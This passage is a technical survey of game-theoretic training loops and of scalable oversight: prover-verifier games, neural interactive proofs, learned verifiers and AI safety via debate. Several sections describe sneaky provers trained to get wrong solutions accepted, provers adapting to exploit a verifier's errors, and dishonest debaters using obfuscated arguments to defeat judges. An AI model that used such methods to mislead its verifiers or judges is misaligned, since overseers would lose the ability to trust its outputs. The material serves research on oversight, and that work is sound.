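A stronger attacker can expose a false equilibrium but can't prove that there isn't one. A strategy's weakness is usually measured by its exploitability, which depends on how well the strongest possible opponent does against it. Exploitability is infeasible to compute exactly in large games, so in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses. It learned to exploit even an agent based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program. A trained opponent's score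 is only a lower bound on what the strongest possible opponent could achieve.

### Fictitious play: the averages settle

In fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951, each player counts how often the other has made each choice and plays a best response to those frequencies. The players don't have to solve a game in every round, as they do in double oracle. Robinson proved, also in 1951, that the frequencies converge to the set of equilibria in every finite zero-sum game.

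The players' current choices need not converge. In the two-module game, the players keep switching modules forever, and only the share of rounds spent on each module approaches one half. The latest version of the learner may be easy to beat on its own, so to benefit from the theorem, a developer would have to keep the earlier versions too and pick one at random for each use.

Convergence can also be very slow. Researchers measure it by the duality gap, which adds up what the two players could gain by switching to their best responses and is zero only at an equilibrium. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap after t rounds is at most proportional to t^(−1/2), so cutting it tenfold takes about 100 times as many rounds. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, refuted this when players may break ties between equally good responses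 in the least helpful way. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, found a game where the gap shrinks at a rate of t^(−1/3) however players break ties.

In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) construct, for every whole number k ≥ 2, a game with (k + 1)² − 5 choices per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), where t is the number of rounds. Their proof was checked in the Lean proof language. For k = 4, each player has 20 choices, and cutting the gap tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. Robinson's theorem still holds for all these games, but no single power of t bounds the gap in all of them.

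Other methods avoid the slow cases. A method's regret is how much less it earns than the best fixed strategy in hindsight, and a no-regret method's average regret falls to zero or below over a long run. If both players use no-regret methods, their average strategies converge to equilibrium, and the gap is at most the sum of their average regrets. A common example is multiplicative weights, which after each round multiplies the probability of every strategy by a factor that increases with the strategy's payoff, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives its total regret after T rounds with n strategies as at most √(T ln n / 2), for payoffs between 0 and 1. With 1,000 strategies per player, about 138,000 rounds therefore guarantee a gap below 0.01 in any such game.

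### Gradient steps that spiral outwards

Neural networks usually learn by gradient steps, small changes to their parameters in the direction that improves the payoff fastest. The simplest game in which this fails has the payoff

f(x, y) = xy

where the learner chooses x to make f small and the verifier chooses y to make it large. One can think of x as how much too long the learner's answers are, and y as the verifier's penalty on length. If answers are too long, the verifier raises the penalty. If the penalty is positive, the learner shortens its answers, and it continues to do so after they have become too short. The only equilibrium is x = 0, y = 0.

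Let both players take a step of size η at the same time. The slope of f is y in the direction of x and x in the direction of y, so the new values are

x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx

Squaring and adding gives

x′² + y′² = x² − 2ηxy + η²y² + y² + 2ηxy + η²x² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

The squared distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + η² in every step, from any starting point except the equilibrium itself. At η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, so the distance doubles in ln 2 / ln √1.01 ≈ 139 steps, while the pair circles the equilibrium a little more than twice. Reducing η to 0.01 increases the doubling time to about 13,900 steps, but the distance still grows. Shrinking the steps over time can stop the growth, but it can never bring the pair closer to equilibrium than it started.

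As the steps become infinitely small, the factor approaches 1 and the spiral becomes a circle. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a general version of this for a family of methods that includes multiplicative weights and a form of gradient play. In continuous time, if a finite zero-sum game has an interior equilibrium (one that gives every strategy a positive probability), almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The proof finds a quantity that stays constant during the run, like the radius of the circle, which prevents runs from escaping. The motion also preserves volume, so a set of starting points cannot shrink to a point.

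If the game has no interior equilibrium, the players gradually abandon every strategy that no equilibrium uses, and may then cycle among the rest. In a verification loop, if a correct candidate exists and every wrong candidate fails at least one available test, no equilibrium gives a wrong candidate any probability. The theorem then implies that the learner's probability of playing a wrong candidate falls to zero, even if the attacker's tests keep changing. But if a wrong candidate passes every available test, some equilibria include it, and the theorem does not imply that the learner will abandon it.

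Real training takes finite steps, which turn cycling into divergence. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) shows that multiplicative weights moves away from an interior equilibrium towards the boundary, where some strategies are almost never played. This happens even if the players use different or decreasing step sizes. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) studies gradient steps of constant size in games with two strategies per player. The strategies again diverge from equilibrium, but average regret falls to zero, so the time averages still converge. A developer therefore can't judge the latest model from a regret bound alone.

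### Looking one step ahead

A small change to the update rule reverses the spiral. The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, first makes a trial step, measures the slopes at the trial point, and then uses those slopes to take the real step from the original point. For f = xy, the trial point is (x − ηy, y + ηx), and the real step gives

x′ = x − η(y + ηx) = (1 − η²)x − ηy

y′ = y + η(x − ηy) = (1 − η²)y + ηx

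Each step now multiplies the squared distance by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴. At η = 0.1 this is 0.9901, so the distance halves in about 139 steps, almost exactly as fast as it doubled before. Each step takes two slope measurements instead of one.

Popov's optimistic gradient method of 1980 saves the extra measurement by using the slope from the previous round as a forecast. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proves that the method converges in its last iterate on problems of the form xᵀAy, meaning that the current strategies converge and not just their average. *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (Cai, 2022) extends such results to constrained problems, including all convex-concave games with smooth payoffs. In a convex-concave game, each player's problem has no misleading local optima when the other's strategy is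 held fixed. After T steps, the error of the extragradient and optimistic methods is at most proportional to 1/√T, and no better general rate is possible for them.

These results assume the players can measure slopes exactly. If each player sees only the payoff of the choices actually made, the average strategies can still approach equilibrium at a rate of t^(−1/2), but the last iterate cannot do better than t^(−1/3) in expectation. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the last iterate can recover the faster rate when each player also sees what the other chose. This suggests that recording the attacker's actual tests as well as the score gives a learner useful information, even when the score is accurate.

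### Neural networks and games without convexity

The payoff of a game between neural networks is generally not convex-concave in their parameters, and such a game may have no equilibrium in pure strategies. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, give the example f(x, y) = (x − y)², with both numbers between 0 and 1. The minimising player does best by matching the other's number and the maximising player by being far from it, so at least one of them can always gain by moving. In a leader-follower version, where the minimiser has to commit first, it would choose 1/2. Deciding whether a game that is not convex-concave has even an approximate solution is NP-hard.

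A more modest aim is a local solution, where neither player can gain more than a small amount by a small move. For smooth payoffs and small enough moves, such points always exist, but Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding one is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. They also prove, without relying on any unproven assumption, that an algorithm limited to querying the payoff and its slopes may need exponentially more queries as the number of parameters grows. By contrast, the number of queries needed to find an approximate local minimum in an ordinary one-player problem is proportional to 1/ε for accuracy ε, whatever the number of parameters.

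The 2020 PPAD proof needed constraints that linked the two players' choices, which does not suit a learner and a verifier with separate parameters. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) removes that requirement by proving the problem PPAD-hard even when each parameter only has to lie between 0 and 1. Both results concern the worst case, so they rule out a fast method that works on every such game (unless every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly) but do not show that any particular training run is hard.

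A loop can also settle into a pattern that contains no solution. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, add a tiny term to the earlier game:

f(x, y) = xy + c(y²/2 − y⁴/4), with c small and positive

In continuous time, the added term changes the squared distance from the origin at a rate of 2c(y² − y⁴). On a circle of radius r, y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8, so the two cancel when r² = 4/3. The pair drifts towards this radius from both sides, so almost every run ends up circling the origin at a distance of about 1.15. Extragradient doesn't help once its steps are small, because its inward pull weakens as the steps shrink, while the drift does not.

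Averaging can make matters worse in such games because it hides the cycle. In another example from Hsieh and colleagues, the average of a cycling run converges to a point that is not a solution. They leave open whether such cycles occur when large networks are trained.

### Equilibria of a misreported game

So far every payoff has been accurate. Now suppose the verifier misreports payoffs, so the players learn from a measured payoff û that differs from the true payoff u by at most ε for every combination of strategies. If the players reach an equilibrium of the measured game, the question is how much one of them could gain in true payoff by changing strategy alone.

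1. The true payoff after the change is at most the measured payoff after it, plus ε.
2. The true payoff before the change is at least the measured payoff before it, minus ε.
3. The true gain is therefore at most the measured gain plus 2ε.
4. At an equilibrium of the measured game, the measured gain is at most zero, so the true gain is at most 2ε.

If measured payoffs are off by at most ε, an equilibrium of the measured game is a 2ε-equilibrium of the true one. This also holds for mixed strategies, because averaging the errors cannot push them above ε. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) proves this and its converse, that every true equilibrium is a 2ε-equilibrium of the measured game. If an imperfect search for responses finds only a γ-equilibrium of the measured game, the result is a (γ + 2ε)-equilibrium of the true one.

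The bound depends on the largest error and can fail if the average error is used instead. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and 1,000 tests, which makes a million combinations. Candidate b always fails one test and always passes the rest. Every other candidate has a 10% chance of failing each test. The verifier reports every payoff correctly except one: it records b as passing the test it fails. The average error is therefore one in a million. In the measured game, b never fails, so the learner plays b and the attacker has no reason to prefer any test. If the attacker happens to choose a test that b does pass, the pair is an equilibrium of the measured game. But in the true game, the attacker could raise its score from 0 to 1, the largest possible gain, by switching to the misreported test.

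Learning makes such cases likely because the learner looks for the candidate with the best measured payoff, and an error in a candidate's favour raises that payoff. In a pass-or-fail game, a single false accept is an error of size 1, so the 2ε bound allows a gain of 2 and guarantees nothing.

Checking the verifier only on the players' current strategies is not enough, because an equilibrium also depends on what would happen if one of them deviated. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (2022) shows how to learn an equilibrium from a fixed dataset if the data cover each player's equilibrium strategy against everything the opponent might do. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) notes that this coverage is also necessary, whereas an agent with no opponent needs data on only one good strategy.

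Measuring every combination is expensive. If repeated measurements are independent and lie between 0 and 1, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all N combinations at once) requires

m = ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

measurements of each one, where δ is the acceptable risk that any average is off by more than ε. For a million combinations with ε and δ both at 0.05, m is 3,501, which makes about 3.5 billion measurements in total. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues reduce the number by dropping combinations once their estimates are good enough for finding equilibria. But repetition removes only random noise, not a fixed blind spot.

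Failing to converge and converging to the equilibrium of the wrong game are therefore separate problems, and fixing the first can cause the second. In the earlier game f = xy, with y between −1 and 1, suppose the verifier measures (x − 0.5)y instead, as if answers half a unit too long were ideal. The measured payoff is never off by more than 0.5. Simultaneous gradient steps spiral away from the point (0.5, 0), and anyone watching the parameters can see that the loop has not settled. Extragradient converges to (0.5, 0), where the measured duality gap is zero. The slopes the verifier measures there are also zero, so they give no sign that moving y to 1 would raise its true payoff from 0 to 0.5.

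## Theorems about prover-verifier games and learned verifiers

Unlike the players in the zero-sum games of the previous section, a prover and a verifier have conflicting interests only when a claim is false. When it is true, both benefit if the verifier accepts it. The value of a finite zero-sum game with mixed strategies is the same whichever player commits first, but in a prover-verifier game the order can determine whether the verifier learns anything from the prover.

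### Who commits first

Anil and colleagues study a verifier that must answer a yes-or-no question about an input x. A stronger prover, which always argues for "yes", sends a message z, and the verifier then gives "yes" a probability. Each player tries to keep a loss low:

- verifier's loss: the average of −log P(correct answer | x, z)
- prover's loss: the average of −log P(yes | x, z)

As in interactive proofs, a good protocol is complete (the verifier accepts some proof of every true claim) and sound (it accepts no proof of a false claim). Anil and colleagues assume that at least one of the verifier's strategies has both properties. Whether the game's equilibria single out such strategies depends on which player commits to a strategy first and on when the players see the case to be decided.

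| Order of choice | Are the equilibria good protocols? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier first, before it sees the case | Yes, exactly the good ones | Nothing |
| Both at once, before they see the case | The good ones are equilibria, but so are some bad ones | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover first, then verifier, then the case appears | No | The prover withholds information |
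| Any order in which the verifier sees the case before choosing | No | The verifier picks a constant answer |

The first row describes a leader-follower (Stackelberg) equilibrium, in which the verifier commits to a strategy knowing that the prover will play its best response. If the verifier commits to a good protocol, the prover sends valid proofs of the true claims and cannot get the false ones accepted, so the verifier's loss is zero. Any other strategy has positive loss, because it either rejects every proof of some true claim or accepts some proof of a false one.

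The logarithm leaves a small gap in this argument. A sound verifier assigns probability zero to "yes" on every false claim, so the prover's average loss is infinite whatever it sends. The prover therefore has no strict reason to prove the true claims. The result holds if the prover breaks ties in the verifier's favour, or if it chooses its message after seeing the case.

The prover behaves very differently when it has to commit to a strategy first. Suppose the input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the question is whether it is 1. If the prover commits to revealing the input, the verifier is always right, but the prover's loss is infinite because "yes" gets a probability of zero whenever the input is 0. If the prover commits to sending the same message every time, the verifier's best response is to give "yes" a probability of 1/2. The prover's loss is then only log 2, so it chooses to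 send a message that tells the verifier nothing about the input.

That uninformative pair of strategies is also a Nash equilibrium when the prover and verifier choose at the same time. The prover's message never changes, so the verifier gains nothing by reading it, and the prover gains nothing by improving it while the verifier ignores it. Both would have to change strategies together to leave this equilibrium. Every verifier-first equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so a developer can look for a Nash equilibrium and then test whether a stronger prover can fool the verifier in it.

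Anil and colleagues also prove that gradient descent reaches the good protocol in a toy version of the problem. The input is again 0 or 1. The prover may always send an ambiguous message, but it can send "1" only when the input is 1 and "0" only when the input is 0. Let a be the probability that it sends "1" on input 1, and b the probability that it sends "0" on input 0. A well-trained verifier then gives "yes" after an ambiguous message a probability of about

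(1 − a) / (2 − a − b)

On input 1, the prover does better with the clear message, so a rises. On input 0, it does better with the ambiguous one, so b falls. A growing share of ambiguous messages therefore comes from input 0. After an ambiguous message, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 50% when a = b = 0.5, but only 9% when a = 0.9 and b = 0. Eventually it says "yes" only to the clear "1". The proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, and the rules of the toy problem prevent the prover from forging the clear message, a restriction that real provers don't face.

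### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, extend the game to problems with many possible answers, such as school mathematics. The prover now writes a solution z to a problem x, and the verifier gives it a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1. The prover plays two roles. In the helpful role, h, it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role, s, it should write incorrect ones that the verifier accepts. Let c(x, z) be 1 if the solution's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The two utilities, averaged over problems (E), are:

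R_V = −½ E[l(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] − ½ E[l(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x)))]

R_P = ½ E[r(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − c(x, s(x)))]

Here l is a loss that is zero only when the score equals the true correctness. The prover's reward r(v, q) depends on the score v and on q, which is 1 if the solution suits the prover's role (correct for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one) and 0 otherwise. The reward must meet two conditions.

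1. A solution that suits the role always earns more than one that doesn't, whatever their scores: r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0).
2. Among solutions that suit the role, a higher score earns more: r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂.

The reward q(1 + v), for example, meets both. Kirchner and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that a verifier and a helpful prover belong to a verifier-first equilibrium if and only if they are complete and sound. Complete now means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and always scores 1. Sound means that every wrong solution any prover could write scores 0.

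In one direction of the proof, if the pair is complete and sound, the verifier's loss is zero, the helpful prover has the highest possible reward, and every wrong solution would give the sneaky prover the same reward, so no player can gain by changing strategy. The other direction starts from an equilibrium, where the verifier's loss must be zero.

- If the helpful prover got some problem wrong, it could switch to a right solution and gain, by the first condition.
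- If it were right but scored below 1, the verifier's loss would be positive.
- Suppose some wrong solution would score above 0. The sneaky prover's current solution to that problem is either right, in which case switching to the wrong one gains by the first condition, or wrong with a score of 0, in which case switching gains by the second. Either way, the prover was not playing its best response.

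The third step requires a sneaky prover that can write any solution, which the theorem assumes by allowing every deterministic function from problems to solutions. If the prover could not produce a particular wrong solution, the verifier could accept that solution without penalty, just as the attacker limited to inputs 0 to 3 found nothing wrong with threshold 4. The step also requires exact best responses, since a prover that stops searching early may miss the one wrong solution that passes. Both utilities contain c, so the game needs ground-truth labels throughout training.

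When the proof takes the verifier's equilibrium loss to be zero, it also assumes that some available verifier can achieve zero loss. In the threshold example, a verifier that sees only how a candidate behaves on inputs 0 to 3 must give thresholds 4 to 8 the same score, p. The helpful prover submits the correct threshold, 5, and the sneaky prover submits 4, 6, 7 or 8. With the usual logarithmic loss, the verifier's best commitment is p = 0.5. The game has an equilibrium, but the score there does not distinguish the correct threshold from four wrong ones.

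None of this shows that training reaches the equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues say they cannot guarantee finding one efficiently when the players are neural networks, and that language models are random and cover only some of the functions the theorem allows. Getting close to equilibrium may not be enough either, because the losses are averages. With a squared-error loss, giving a wrong solution full marks on a one-in-a-million problem adds only 0.0000005 to the verifier's loss.

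### Separating solving from explaining

Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness requires the helpful prover to solve every problem, so the same training has to make the prover's solutions both correct and easy to check. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give these two jobs to different models. A solver is trained beforehand only to be correct, then stays fixed. A translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check, and the game rewards the translator for keeping the solver's final answer, whether or not that answer is right. A sneaky translator still argues for wrong answers, and it receives the correct answer so that it can avoid giving it.

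The translator's utility is the same as R_P, except that faithfulness replaces correctness in the helpful half. Completeness now requires the verifier to accept the translated solution if it is right. Soundness still requires a score of 0 for every wrong solution. Kim and Lee prove that a translator and verifier are in a verifier-first equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the pair is complete and sound.

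The proof differs mainly in how it handles problems that the solver gets wrong. On these problems, the faithful translator must defend a wrong answer, so both translators are trying to fool the verifier, and at equilibrium both fail. The verifier therefore rejects the solver's wrong answers, and the equilibrium no longer depends on a prover that can solve everything.

Kim and Lee explicitly assume that the verifier can choose to be a perfect classifier, but a weaker assumption would be enough. The verifier only needs a strategy that rejects every wrong solution and accepts at least one way of writing each right one, because the faithful translator will then write the solution that way. A verifier might have such a strategy without being able to solve the problems, just as a reader can check a proof without being able to find it. But neither theorem provides a way to tell whether a particular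 small network has one.

### Conversations and worst-case errors

The theorems so far require a perfect protocol to exist. The theory of interactive proofs allows small errors and gets much of its power from them. In a classic example, the prover claims that two networks of points and links differ in more than their labels. The verifier secretly picks one at random, shuffles the labels of its points and asks the prover which one it was. A powerful prover can always tell if the claim is true, but can only guess if it is false, and then passes half the time. A false claim survives 20 independent rounds about once in a million attempts.

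In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) build a general framework that covers such conversations. The completeness error, ε_c, is the highest probability that the verifier rejects a true claim when the intended prover defends it. The soundness error, ε_s, is the highest probability that it accepts a false claim from any prover. They call a protocol valid if ε_c + ε_s < 1, which means that Youden's index is positive when computed from these worst-case error rates.

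If the soundness error ε_s must be zero, an efficient verifier can check only problems in the class NP, whose "yes" answers have short proofs. If some error is allowed, a verifier that exchanges messages with the prover can check every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the input size. Both results allow the prover unlimited computing power.

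Hammond and Adam-Day show that Anil and colleagues' result fails once the verifier may choose at random and make soundness errors. A valid protocol may then not be a verifier-first equilibrium, and such an equilibrium may not be a valid protocol. This happens because the loss is an average over claims, so the verifier can reduce it by doing well on common cases and badly on rare ones. Suppose 99% of claims are true. A careful protocol that errs 10% of the time on both true and false claims has an average error of 10%. A verifier that ignores the prover and accepts a random 99% of claims has an average error of about 2%, although it accepts 99% of the false ones. Its logarithmic loss is also lower than the careful protocol's.

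They therefore replace the averages with worst cases. The verifier minimises ε_c + ε_s, and the prover minimises ε_c − ε_s, so the prover does better when claims pass, whether they are true or false. With these losses, if a valid protocol exists, a pair is valid if and only if it is an approximate verifier-first equilibrium. The approximation is loose, because it covers any pair whose two errors add up to less than 1. For example, a protocol with a soundness error of 0.9 qualifies if its completeness error is below 0.1. Repetition can reduce such errors, but only if the verifier makes fresh random choices each time.

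The theorem reduces finding a protocol to finding an equilibrium, which may be no easier. One difficulty is that average error is much easier to estimate from training examples than worst-case error. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding a third player that picks the hardest true claim and the hardest false claim, and they prove that this leaves the equilibria unchanged. But the difficulty then shifts to the third player, which must be able to search all possible inputs.

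The other difficulty is that the verifier's updates have to account for how the prover will respond. A known method makes the prover learn much faster than the verifier, the reverse of the toy proof above, and corrects the verifier's updates for that response. It converges near a local equilibrium with high probability, but the correction requires inverting a matrix with a row for every prover parameter, which is impractical for a large network. An approximation that needs less compute may fail to converge.

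### How many mistakes a learning verifier makes

Unlike an equilibrium theorem, learning theory bounds the number of mistakes on the way to equilibrium if the verifier picks its checking rule from a known class H and at least one rule in H is always right.

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) first considers solutions drawn from a fixed distribution, with the first faulty step labeled. The number of examples a verifier needs follows the earlier formula for a fixed test suite, with the rules in H in place of the candidates. For 1,024 rules, 993 examples are enough for 95% confidence that any rule that fits them all has an error rate below 1%. The guarantee fails if the prover reacts to the verifier's rulings. If it learns that its third step failed, it can replace that step and try again until something passes. If each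 wrong attempt had an independent 1% chance of passing, at least one of 100 attempts would pass 63% of the time. The new attempts may also be unlike any of the training examples.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, drop the fixed distribution. Solutions arrive in any order, and an opponent may choose each one after seeing all the earlier rulings. The verifier either accepts a solution or names its first faulty step, and an expert then reveals the truth. Missing the first faulty step counts as a false accept, and objecting to a correct step as a false reject. (*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) treats the mirror case, in which debaters know the class of possible verifiers but not which one they face.)

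If both kinds of error count equally, the verifier can use the halving algorithm, with the expert now checking the verifier's work. It then makes at most log₂ |H| mistakes, or 10 for |H| = 1,024. For some classes, no procedure can guarantee a bound of lower order than log |H|.

A verifier that must never falsely accept has to reject a step whenever any surviving rule rejects it. Each false reject then eliminates at least one rule, so the verifier makes at most |H| − 1 mistakes, or 1,023 for 1,024 rules. Some classes reach this limit. Suppose there are 1,024 possible solutions, exactly one is wrong, and each rule rejects a different one. The verifier must reject every new solution in case it is the wrong one, so an opponent can cause 1,023 mistakes by presenting the right ones in turn. If the verifier may make a single false accept, it can accept everything until the wrong solution appears,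 and it makes at most one mistake.

Other classes benefit less from the first false accept. Balcan and colleagues give a general bound for a verifier that may make at most k false accepts: the total number of mistakes need not exceed the largest m for which

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k + 1) ≤ |H|

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. For 1,024 rules, this gives:

| False accepts allowed | Bound on all mistakes |
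|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 |
| 5 or more | 10 |

They also define a quantity that gives the exact optimum for each class and budget, and a procedure that achieves it. Before each ruling, the procedure calculates how many further mistakes an opponent could force if it wrongly accepted and if it wrongly rejected, counting a false accept against the budget. It then chooses the ruling for which this number is smaller.

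The number of extra mistakes a verifier must make to avoid false accepts depends on more than the size of the class. Take a puzzle with 10 moves, each of which may or may not be legal, which again gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules. A verifier that accepts only moves the expert has already approved never makes a false accept. It learns a new legal move from each false reject, so it makes at most 10 mistakes. At the other extreme, Balcan and colleagues describe an infinite class in which d − 1 mistakes are enough if the verifier may make d − 1 false accepts, but no finite bound on mistakes exists if it may make fewer.

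A designer may prefer to assign a penalty to each error. In the class with one wrong solution among 1,024, the lowest total penalty a verifier can guarantee is the smaller of the penalty for one false accept and the combined penalty for 1,023 false rejects. Caution is worthwhile there only if the penalty for a false accept is more than 1,023 times the penalty for a false reject.

All these bounds hold no matter how the prover chooses its solutions, even if it is learning to exploit the verifier. The prover can therefore find only a limited number of errors, however long the run lasts. This limit requires that H contain a perfect rule and that the expert review accepted solutions as well as rejected ones. If nobody reviews a wrongly accepted solution, it eliminates no rules from H, and the prover can use it again.

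Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the prover gets each next step right half the time. It completes a correct solution about once in a million attempts. With an accurate verifier that checks each step, up to 12 tries per step are enough to finish with a probability above 99%. Balcan and colleagues prove that a learned verifier can achieve a similar improvement. The verifier's false accepts determine how often the system returns a wrong solution, while its false rejects mainly make the system answer "I don't know". The prover may adapt to the verifier's rulings within a problem but starts afresh on the next, so the result does not cover a prover whose weights change in training.

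The verifier also has to train on the consequences of its own decisions. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which the prover behaves normally until the verifier wrongly rejects a correct step, after which the prover often proposes a wrong step that it otherwise almost never uses. A perfect verifier never triggers this behaviour, so recordings of one contain almost no examples of it. A verifier that learns from m such recordings must either reject correct solutions at a rate that does not shrink as m grows, or accept wrong ones at a rate of at least the order of d/m, where d measures how rich the class of rules is. A verifier that trains on its own sessions, with the expert's corrections, can reduce its false-accept rate to roughly 1/m and its false-reject rate to roughly d/m.

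## Theorems about debate before a judge who can err

Balcan and colleagues' bounds on a learning verifier's mistakes require an expert who can find the first faulty step in any solution. Debate is meant for solutions that no person could check in full, so an opponent looks for the faulty step instead. One debater, Alice, defends an answer. The other, Bob, points to a part of her argument that he says is false, and Alice must defend that part in more detail. This repeats until they disagree about one small step, which the judge checks. The judge only has to confirm a counterexample that Bob has found.

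### A short debate about a long computation

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). In each round, she must split the disputed range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to her claim for the whole range, and Bob disputes one of them.

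| Disputed range | Alice's count | Her counts for the halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge does four additions, tests whether 15 is prime, and rules against Alice. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about all numbers up to 100 bits long (more than 10³⁰ of them) takes 100 rounds. If Alice gives true counts throughout, Bob has no winning reply.

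Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. Unlike the single-prover proofs that also cover PSPACE, debate still works when some steps depend on a human's answers, which can't be derived from a formula.

The theorem assumes optimal play. Bob has to know which half contains the false count, so he must be able to count the primes himself. Irving and colleagues hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they leave it to experiments to show where this is true. They also describe how training could cycle if both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies, which would let one return to lying and win for a while.

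The theorem also assumes that the judge is right about the final step. Suppose the judge believes that 15 is prime. Alice then wins by claiming seven. If she claims six, Bob can lead the debate to 15, where she loses. Optimal play produces the count implied by the judge's verdicts, so one wrong verdict among 16 numbers, or among 10³⁰, is enough to make the loop settle on a wrong answer.

### Obfuscated arguments

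A debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano think Bob might win this debate by explaining to the judge why such a flaw is hard to find. They saw no similar way to discredit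 the dishonest physics arguments.

In their recipe for such arguments, Alice chooses a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. She argues that the subclaim supports her answer, then repeats the process. She does not know which of her subclaims are false, so questioning her cannot reveal the false ones.

Checking a few steps at random doesn't help much. Suppose an argument splits into 10 subclaims, each of which splits into 10 more, and so on for six levels. This makes a million small steps, and one is false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the flaw. If the judge initially thought the argument equally likely to be right or wrong, 100 clean checks should raise the probability that it is right from 50% to only 50.0025%. For a 95% chance of finding the flaw, the judge must check 950,000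 steps.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. These are roughly the conclusions with a proof short enough for a computer to check in full, possibly using random choices. Random checks work only if the argument is small or if overturning it would take many flaws.

### Limiting the work of the honest side

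Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob checks the steps and names a wrong one, and the judge looks only at that step. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater's work is at most on the order of T log T, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however large T is. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge can also decide a question of n bits by reading only on the order of log n bits of the transcript.

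The disadvantage is that Alice has to write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a human can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters then have to work with subclaims again, which makes obfuscation possible.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the subclaims but change Bob's task. Instead of finding the flaw, he estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to find an estimate that is wrong. (The protocol dates from 2025. The 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.)

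Let d be the number of levels in the argument, and let ρ be a limit on how sensitive each claim is to errors in its subclaims. The debate runs as follows.

1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability produces a provisional answer. Alice receives 1/ρ^(d+1) if it matches hers.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
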